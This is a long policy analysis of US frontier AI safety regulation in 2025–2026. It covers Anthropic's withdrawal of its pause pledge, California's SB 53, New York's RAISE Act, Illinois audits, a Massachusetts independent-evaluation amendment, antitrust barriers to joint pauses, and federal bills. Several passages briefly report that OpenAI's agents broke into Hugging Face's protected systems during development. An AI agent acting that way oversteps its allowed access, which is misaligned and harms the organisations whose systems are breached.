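In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had expected its danger thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials finished after more powerful models had already appeared. The second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate", and the third was the difficulty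 of meeting the highest requirements alone. RAND's fifth and strictest security level was not currently possible, according to RAND, and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future requirements loosely enough to meet them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Karnofsky had pushed for the change since February 2025, and he said the old policy was already doing damage inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next danger thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that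 models were less capable, or safeguards stronger, than the evidence might suggest. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

If that is right, a unilateral pledge can make a company's tests less reliable. An alarming result would badly hurt A and its staff, while B, which promised nothing, could report the same result without being penalized. A law that imposed the pause on both would not remove the temptation to avoid such results, because each company would still want its own model to pass. Somebody else would need to run the tests or at least check them.

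Karnofsky also disagrees with part of the official explanation. He does not regard the race as a coordination problem, and he strongly doubts that it fits the prisoner's dilemma. He writes that some unnamed companies not far behind the leaders would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also exploit a rival's pause, but they would still prefer a rule that stopped everyone. If Karnofsky means that some developers would rather race even when everyone else is willing to slow down, those developers will fight a common rule.

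### Why SB 53 did not prevent it

Anthropic counted laws such as SB 53 among its policy's successes because they made other developers publish frameworks like its own. But SB 53 imposed only the less demanding part of Anthropic's promises on its competitors. It did not require any developer to protect its models from a foreign state or to stop training until it could, so a company that did either would still have done so alone. Dropping the pledge did not break the law either, because Anthropic had put its legally binding commitments in a separate document.

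Anthropic's choices fit this explanation. It kept protections it had already paid for, increased its disclosure beyond what the law required, and withdrew the promises that could have stopped its work for years. This is only one company's decision, and the law did not cause it, since Karnofsky's campaign began seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. But the law also gave Anthropic no reason to expect its rivals to take the same costly precautions.

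Other explanations make the episode weaker evidence that caution carries a competitive penalty. Most of the press treated it as a company retreating from its principles. The Wall Street Journal cited competitive pressure, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considered an oversimplified but not wrong explanation. The penalty for caution is itself a competitive pressure, so the two explanations overlap. The difference is whether Anthropic still wanted to take the precautions but could not do so alone, or had come to care more about growth. Outsiders could not tell which was true until a law or an agreement made Anthropic's rivals take the same precautions.

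Perhaps the pledge was never firm. Karnofsky emphasizes that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had included escape clauses, although he accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression that it was binding itself. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause. If so, withdrawing the pledge changed little. Anthropic had also adjusted its requirements in May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, when it decided that they need not protect against sophisticated insiders because the dangers at that level did not warrant it.

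But some of Anthropic's employees had presented the pledge as firm. Mowshowitz quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and citing the bolded sentence that promised one. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that they would never move. Another critic, Oliver Habryka, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky's description of the pressure on risk assessments also suggests that the pledge had some force, because nobody would worry about crossing a threshold that had no consequences.

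The technical difficulty is also real, but the competitive explanation still holds. A developer that can't yet protect a dangerous model can wait until it can, and waiting becomes unacceptable mainly because other developers won't wait.

### GovAI's verdict

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the policy but became more positive as they studied it. They agreed that the collective action problem was real and compared three choices. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but by its own account it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They preferred the third choice, which was for Anthropic to admit that it would not pause alone and to publish more about the dangers.

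They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pause pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while a report admitting high risk would not. Other companies might also copy the retreat without adding the disclosure. Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress, since the policy requires outside review only for extremely capable models and heavily redacted reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own without much sacrifice, for example a minimum budget for safety work or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

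Their criticism most relevant to legislation was that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. If strict safeguards are commercially viable only under a common rule, asking for that rule is the main safety measure left to Anthropic. They thought the company was doing less than its own argument called for, though they recognized that the political climate made it hard to do more. Three months later Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous releases, which partly answered their criticism.

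Dropping the pledge may have made such a law harder to pass. Karnofsky found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, so they can more easily require what developers already do. Wiener had used this approach when he presented his bills as codifying the companies' promises. After February, Anthropic no longer had a promise to pause that a bill could codify. Karnofsky conceded that regulators might now dismiss the industry-wide recommendations as empty talk. They might also conclude that they "can't leave this up to the companies", and he agrees.

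### Why the companies can't simply agree to stop

If no developer will stop alone, the leading ones could try to stop together. In June, according to Felstead, the Anthropic Institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months, with no agreement among them to do so. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab stopped.

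A formal agreement could break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to limit output.

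Suppose A and B agree to hold back their new models for three months. Customers are left with the old models, and neither company has to worry that the other will offer something better. Two companies that only wanted to avoid the expense of competing could sign the same agreement. A and B may have a much better motive, but a court that applied the per se rule would not consider it.

Felstead, a researcher in antitrust law, shows that the legal risk depends on how the companies organize the pause. His example is a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk, because section 1 requires an agreement. A formal pact carries the highest risk. Each company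 could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

To trust one another to keep the pact, the companies would need firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, a way to verify that everyone had stopped and consequences for anyone who hadn't. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but much easier to abandon.

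Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally produces better results, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

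AI companies could reply that their case is different. Felstead acknowledges that the dangers are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product, and that a court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only after a failed test. But to find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation, class actions by customers and damages of three times the harm. A promise of leniency from the federal government would not remove that risk, because state attorneys general can bring their own cases.

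The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked for protection for joint safety work. Felstead thinks new guidelines would help if they explained when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

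He thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold, A and B would each be obeying the law, which is not a conspiracy. The statute would protect only the conduct it required, however. A can lawfully promise to pause in the framework it publishes under SB 53. But if A and B agreed that both their frameworks would include that promise, they would again be competitors agreeing to limit what they sell.

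## New York, Illinois and Massachusetts: state rules after SB 53

New York nearly enacted the ban that SB 53 leaves out. In June 2025, about three months before Newsom signed the California law, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. In early 2026 they passed the amendments, which removed the ban.

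### What New York gave up

| | Passed in June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | no ban |
| Developers with the main duties | more than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
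| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Oversight | the attorney general and the state's homeland security agency | a dedicated office as well |

Under the first text, company B would still have judged first whether its filter made the remaining risk acceptable, but if it judged badly, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release. The $10 million fine would have mattered less, because it is a sixtieth of the $600 million B gains by releasing three months early. Under the final text, as in California, B can lawfully release the model if it follows its own rules and reports honestly, so A's delay costs A as much as before.

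The first text would also have applied in full to a newcomer that had spent $300 million on training but had few sales. The final text, like SB 53, exempts such a company from the heavier duties.

In return, developers got two similar laws where they might have had two different ones. A safety framework written for California will largely work for New York too, and Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for the leading technology states. This saves legal work but does little for a company that wants to be more careful than its rivals. SB 53 had already put A and B under the same light duties, and a second, similar law leaves both as free as before to choose their own rules.

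New York monitors developers more closely than California does. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes the rest of the system, which centres on a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Large developers must register with the office, pay it charges and send it an assessment of catastrophic risks every quarter. From 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, they must also file a disclosure statement at least every other year. The public can report suspected incidents, and the office will publish a yearly report with any changes to the law that it recommends.

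The office belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). New York will have staff whose main job is to read incident reports, whereas California's reports go to an emergency agency with many other jobs. That should make New York more likely to notice a violation, though much depends on how many people it hires. In September 2026, little more than three months before the law was to take effect, Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee.

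### Who wanted which version

Andreessen Horowitz opposed the June 2025 text, as it had opposed SB 1047. The AI Alliance, a trade group whose members include Meta and IBM, also opposed the June text. Anthropic took no official position, but Jack Clark, one of its founders, thought the bill was too broad and worried that it could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations.

Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the version that Hochul signed. Rebecca Kern, a policy reporter, told Broadband Breakfast that they had also helped to shape it. By September 2026 OpenAI listed RAISE among the laws it had supported (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The companies' support came after amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine by 90%, which fits the pattern of SB 1047 and SB 53. But the same amendments also aligned New York's law with California's,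 so it is unclear from the companies' reactions whether they cared more about the lighter duties or the matching text.

Some investors continued to oppose the act's sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a political committee funded largely by Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named him its first target in November 2025 and kept advertising against him after Hochul signed the milder text. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, and the group spent $450,000 supporting Bores. Brockman spent his own money, so the campaign against Bores is not proof of what OpenAI wanted. But it gave legislators in other states a reason to expect similar opposition if they wrote a strict bill, even if their governor later weakened it.

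### Following the rules and judging the rules

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which became law in 2026, requires developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California and New York do not require any independent check of developers' work. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires.

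Company B would easily pass a compliance audit of this kind, because its framework requires only a meeting of senior managers before each release. Company A promised to hold a dangerous model until a repaired version passed the same tests, so its auditor would have much more to check. If A's engineers changed one of the tests halfway through, the auditor would report it.

The audit therefore makes it riskier to give a strict promise but not a vague one, so A's lawyers have another reason to recommend a framework like B's.

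Compliance audits are still useful because an auditor with access to the records could discover that a company had skipped a promised test, without any employee having to risk a career to report it. These audits pose the greatest risk to companies that publish impressive rules and ignore them.

An evaluator who assesses the danger itself checks whether B's model, with its filter, still gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and whether B's evidence supports its view that the remaining risk is acceptable. The evaluator can find that the evidence doesn't support that view even if B followed its framework to the letter. Only this second kind of check addresses the problem of self-written rules, because someone other than B judges how much danger is acceptable.

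Both kinds need people who are competent and independent, and California's legislature passed two bills in 2026 to help supply them. As Lehane describes them, Senate Bill 813 would set up a process for designating organizations qualified to assess AI risks, and Assembly Bill 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency. OpenAI endorsed both on 9 September, when they were on their way to Newsom. The bills would create and supervise assessors, but Lehane doesn't mention any requirement that developers hire one. He wrote that OpenAI would rather see Congress require technical assessments, but that California could set the rules in the meantime. He also acknowledged that the company had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it was now supporting, and said it had changed its position because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

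### The Massachusetts amendment

Massachusetts went furthest, at least on paper. The economic development bill that reached its Senate in July 2026 would have required large developers to write safety frameworks and let the attorney general sue those that broke the rules. It would only have set up a commission to consider whether to require outside checks, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. During the debate, Senator Rush offered an amendment to make those checks compulsory. The Senate passed the bill on 23 July, and Senator Barry Finegold, who led the bill, promised "commonsense guardrails" alongside $75 million to develop and apply AI (Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026)).

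The amendment, published by the Massachusetts Senate (2026), includes a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois and adds a separate evaluation.

1. At least every 180 days, the developer publishes a risk report on the models it has released, and on any model its own staff use that is materially more capable than those. The report estimates the danger that remains after safeguards, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion.
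2. Within 30 days of each report, the developer engages an outside evaluator. Whatever the timing of its reports, it must have an evaluation at least every 120 days.
3. The evaluator gets the unredacted documents and access to the developer's most capable models, and the developer has to give reasonable answers to its questions.
4. The evaluator makes its own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk, including any added risk from models that can automate AI research. It also judges how rigorous the developer's report is and states whether it disagrees with any of the claims.
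5. Within 30 days of delivering its findings to the developer, the evaluator publishes them, with limited redactions.

The developer chooses the evaluator and pays it unless the state arranges other funding. Payment may not depend on the result, and the evaluator must tell the attorney general about its financial ties. But the developer may still respond to a harsh report by hiring a different evaluator four months later. To limit this, the amendment calls on the attorney general to look for pooled funding. It also allows evaluators to be publicly rated on the quality of their work, which would give them a reputation to protect and less reason to please the developer.

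This may come too late to help A. If B releases its model the day after one evaluation ends, the next may not finish for 120 days, and its readers may wait another 30. By then B will have had the newest model on sale for five months, two months longer than A's delay. B would have more reason to worry if its staff had been using the model before release, because its risk report should then have covered the model and the evaluator might have examined it in time.

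Even a damning evaluation would not take B's model off the market because, as Ryan notes, the state could not use the findings to halt development. But it might give the attorney general a case. A developer must give enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree with its estimate of the danger, and if an independent expert who has seen everything firmly disagrees, that is a sign the developer did not. A court would have to decide whether that amounted to a violation. B's customers and employees would also learn something from the evaluation that they could not learn from a document B wrote about itself.

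### Three companies, three positions

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that this put it at odds with other large technology companies. Anthropic's policy already commits it to a risk report every three to six months, so it would have to change less than a rival that publishes nothing similar. But its policy requires outside review only in limited cases, and the Massachusetts bill would bring in an outside evaluator every four months regardless. This added burden makes the bill a better test of Anthropic's willingness to accept binding rules than SB 53 was.

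OpenAI wants Massachusetts to copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy team, told Ryan that the Illinois audit is like a yearly car inspection, which checks things like the brake lights and windshield wipers, while the Massachusetts evaluations are like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison conveys the difference in effort well, but it makes the Illinois audit sound stricter than it is, because the state sets the standards for a car inspection and an Illinois developer writes many of its own.

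Fowler's company also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the dangers legislators fear. This concern deserves some weight, because defenders need good tools before attackers get them. But the amendment's evaluation rules don't require developers to wait for an evaluator's report before releasing a model. The reviews could still slow releases by taking up safety staff's time, and a company expecting bad publicity might fix its model first. Every large developer would then face similar pressure to delay, which is roughly what supporters of a common rule want.

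Google objects that no testing standards exist yet, which leaves developers unsure what an evaluation will find and whether they have complied. This account is second-hand, from Drecksler (2026), *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*, a short summary of The Information's reporting. The objection is sound, and it agrees with the Institute for Security and Technology's finding that experts lack accepted ways to measure several of the worst dangers. Two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about similar models, which would put the developer with the stricter evaluator at a disadvantage.

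The amendment doesn't solve this, because it requires the attorney general to publish standards for who may act as an evaluator but not for how to test a model. The standards could also arrive after companies have to hire evaluators. The attorney general would have a year to prepare them, and the duty to hire was due to begin on 1 January 2027 for companies that had already been large developers for 180 days.

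But developers already release models without agreed tests, and each time somebody inside the company decides that the danger is acceptable. Even without a national standard, an evaluator can check whether that person's reasoning is sound, whether the tests covered the obvious methods of attack, and whether the company left out inconvenient results. The lack of standards would be a much stronger objection if one evaluator's opinion could block a release.

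### An unfinished bill

The proposal still needed the agreement of the Massachusetts House and Governor Maura Healey, whose own version of the bill included no such safeguards. In September, Healey called for federal regulation of AI, according to *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (NewBostonPost, 2026). Finegold also thinks regulation should be a federal priority but wants states to act in the meantime, according to *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026).

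By mid-November the economic development bill was with a committee of six legislators from the two chambers, who had until 5 January 2027 to agree on a text (NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch*, 2026). It was one of about 13 bills still stuck at that stage, according to Boston 25 News' *Mass. senator says Beacon Hill 'paralysis' is delaying energy affordability bill* (2026). Because the bill also covers housing, electric scooters and research funding, negotiators could drop the AI rules to settle a dispute over another part of it. They could also keep the yearly audit and delete the evaluations, which would give OpenAI most of what it asked for.

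### Does "reverse federalism" make a national rule?

Anthropic and OpenAI both appeal to uniformity, but Anthropic wanted the same duties for every developer when it endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI wants the same duties in every state. Both would prefer a federal law. Anthropic has criticized a patchwork of state rules too, though it added that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

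Under the strategy OpenAI calls reverse federalism, states pass laws that mirror one another, creating a de facto national standard that Congress can then adopt. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) argued that these laws should all require published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have access to classified information. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources from safety, especially at startups and small companies. The concern about small companies applies poorly to the bills in dispute, which reserve their costliest requirements for large developers.

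One state can give every developer the same duties without other states mirroring its law. Leading developers generally sell the same models across the country, so an evaluation of a model's dangers in Massachusetts also covers the model people use in Ohio. If the law binds every large developer that does business in Massachusetts, then A and B both have to hire evaluators, even if no other state requires it. Where state laws differ, a company can usually satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every serious incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will rarely miss California's 15-day deadline.

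This depends on whether developers are unwilling to give up the state's customers. About one in nine Americans live in California and about one in fifty in Massachusetts, so a developer's threat to withhold a model would be more believable in Massachusetts than in California. Developers would find it much harder to abandon several states with the same rule.

Matching laws also give the public more than one enforcer. If three states each have a one-in-three chance of catching and punishing a violation, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

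1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70 percent

The three attorneys general would not have fully independent chances of catching a violation, since they would read the same published documents and depend on the same whistleblowers. Still, a lax attorney general in one state would matter less.

The fines would still be too small to deter B. With a $1 million penalty in each of the three states, B could expect to pay $1 million on average for a release that earns it $600 million. Even if all fifty states adopted New York's $3 million maximum for repeated violations and punished the same release, B would pay $150 million and keep $450 million.

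States that copy a law also copy its gaps. An earlier frontier AI bill in the Massachusetts Legislature borrowed California's title and its definition of catastrophic risk. *Amendment #166 to H5562*, offered to the House version of the state's economic development bill, counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. California's law has the same wording, which is why OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Other states that adopt this wording may not be told about the next such attack.

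A strict form of reverse federalism would also stop the common standard from improving. Illinois departed from the shared model by adding audits. OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the Illinois bill and now counts audits among the elements every state should adopt. Massachusetts would go a step beyond Illinois by adding evaluations. OpenAI has partly accepted that states can go further in this way. In a summer newsletter, it named Massachusetts as the latest state to move towards alignment (OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI*), and in September Lehane wrote that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place". He said OpenAI supported the independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation, but he did not mention the evaluations.

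The company's best reason for drawing the line there is its argument about federal expertise. But Massachusetts would not ask its own officials to test models, and a federal agency could still run better tests. Until Congress requires such tests, leaving them to the federal government means that no law requires them.

Few states have joined so far. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists only one other with a frontier law, Connecticut, which covers only internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote a bill with California's thresholds for computing power and revenue ($500 million) and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The bill also required child protection plans for popular chatbots. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House told the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "unfixable",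 and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). OpenAI's newsletter had described the Republican administration and the big Democratic-led states as agreeing, in effect, that the country needs national standards, but the administration plainly didn't see that as a reason for Republican states to adopt the Democratic states' standards.

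The bill did not stop Fiefia from winning a state Senate primary in June, with 69.5 percent of the vote against a sitting senator. In November Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more states. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster than Congress. State legislators can start from the Illinois law, which Anthropic and OpenAI helped negotiate, or from the Massachusetts amendment, which OpenAI and Google oppose.

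## The push for one national rule, June to December 2026

The competitive argument supports a federal law more strongly than any state law. A federal law would bind companies A and B wherever their offices were, and neither could escape it by giving up its customers in one state. A single federal official could also take a dangerous model off the market for the whole country.

Congress could also make matters worse. It could adopt SB 53's central duty, that each large developer write and follow its own safety rules, and bar the states from requiring more. B could then keep the framework that requires only a managers' meeting, and Massachusetts could no longer make B hire an evaluator to judge its filter. Sacha Haworth, who runs an advocacy group called the Tech Oversight Project, made this complaint about a House draft in June, saying it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according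 to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A high ceiling would do less harm, but the states still could not respond if the technology outgrew the federal rule.

### Overriding the states without Congress

The Trump administration first tried to remove state AI laws by executive action, after Congress had refused to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

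Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order could still put pressure on a state. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder one before any court had ruled. The order put no safety duty on any developer, so if it had succeeded completely, A and B would have had equal duties only because neither would have had any.

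In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The first serious bipartisan attempt came on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. A few days earlier, Trump had signed another order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

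The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The federal audits and disclosure rules would have expired at the same time as that ban unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

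Two software trade groups supported the draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, attacked its limits on the states. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said it could not be a basis for productive dialogue, according to Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Some critics would have objected to almost any limit on state authority. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, said the unions opposed preempting state authority over the development or use of AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states also wrote to oppose the freeze, and warned that companies would use it to challenge other state laws in court.

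Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July.

### How the companies' positions moved

OpenAI published a federal plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, seven weeks before it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The plan proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Developers would have to take part, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under this plan, B would have to publish CAISI's criticism of its filter and explain its response, but could then release the model on schedule while A waited.

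The plan also called for companies to report serious incidents involving "deployed models". The Hugging Face attack involved at least one unreleased model, so a law with that wording might not have required a report.

By 9 September OpenAI was asking for more. Lehane argued that developers should have to notify an organization promptly if their model breaks into its protected systems during development or testing. He also asked governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but didn't say who should have the power to order a stop. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

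The news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Standard, called this a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. That fairly describes OpenAI's record in California, where AFP reported that it had lobbied against some of the bills it now endorsed. But in June, before the attack, OpenAI had already asked for compulsory federal evaluations and enforceable penalties. The attack seems to have changed which accidents OpenAI thought the law should cover, and perhaps how urgently it wanted a law, though Lehane cited the jump in AI capabilities.

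Anthropic's requests became more detailed and in one respect more cautious. After Amodei's June proposal to let the government block dangerous releases and his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company gave members of Congress a draft bill. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the draft would let the government halt a model only for a near-term danger of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and only if a federal judge agreed. The industry-wide slowdown Amodei had called for in his essay would need a different law.

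Other companies cared more about having a single standard than about what it required. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that had opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, about $561 billion of it in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, 131 of which passed in 2025, so it is of very little use for estimating the cost of the handful that deal with catastrophic risk.

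### The proposals side by side

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most developed federal proposal. Its main competitor in the House is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Senators discussed a third approach, a duty of care, but had not agreed on a bill. The table's coverage thresholds for Anthropic's draft come from the framework Anthropic published in June.

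| | Who it covers | Main duty | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties at two levels of revenue and spending | follow a published safety framework and undergo audits; the largest also hire licensed assessors | commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | no state duties on disclosure, outside checks or incident reports |
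| Anthropic's draft | developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | test models, publish safety plans, undergo regular outside evaluation | a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | overrides some laws on the same subjects |
| Senate talks | no agreed text | take reasonable precautions and prove it on request | no agreed text | no agreed text |
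| AI Kill Switch Act | systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned $500 million in the previous year | keep the ability to shut the system down, report incidents within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security, after an incident | its sponsor opposes a federal ceiling |

#### Who decides that a model is safe enough

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The lower tier would cover a well-funded newcomer that had spent $2 billion but had only $60 million in revenue. SB 53 exempts such a company from its heavier duties.

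But coverage could shrink over time. The bill lets a new under secretary of commerce raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. If better methods let a rival match A's model with half of 10^26 operations, that rival would have no duties under the act until Congress amended it.

The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which California does not do. If those requirements included a real test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, B could no longer satisfy the law with a managers' meeting. But the bill only requires Commerce to cover a list of subjects, so the minimum could be very low.

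Each of the largest developers would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only by the developer's own staff. The assessor would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hide a bad result. An assessor could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

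The bill's standard for "adequate" protection can let a model pass without a worthwhile repair. It requires only enough protection to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose B's model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and carries a 5 percent chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes easily. Now suppose a three-month repair would cut the chance of disaster to 1 percent and delay $2 billion worth of benefits. The repair would reduce the expected loss by $4 billion and leave society $2 billion better off, but the model passes without it. A sensible test would compare releasing now with releasing after the repair, and Commerce might be able to add one through its minimum requirements for assessments.

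B could also reject an assessor's advice. It would have 14 days to describe what it planned to do, and the assessor would have another seven to state whether the plan was good enough. The bill penalizes a developer that skips these steps, but it does not list ignoring the advice as a violation. It instructs Commerce to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules would determine whether B could face consequences beyond bad publicity for ignoring the assessor.

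#### Fines and stop orders

A developer that broke the ordinary rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. If B violated a binding promise for the whole of its three-month head start, the most it could owe for that violation would be about

90 days × $1 million = $90 million

That is 90 times the maximum under SB 53 but less than a sixth of the $600 million that B gains. The bill would also let the federal attorney general, and any state attorney general who signed up to receive the reports, ask a court to order compliance. Such an order could end the head start early, provided B had made the promise or Commerce had required it.

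The emergency power is much stronger. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 more days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding. B could ask for a hearing but could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds.

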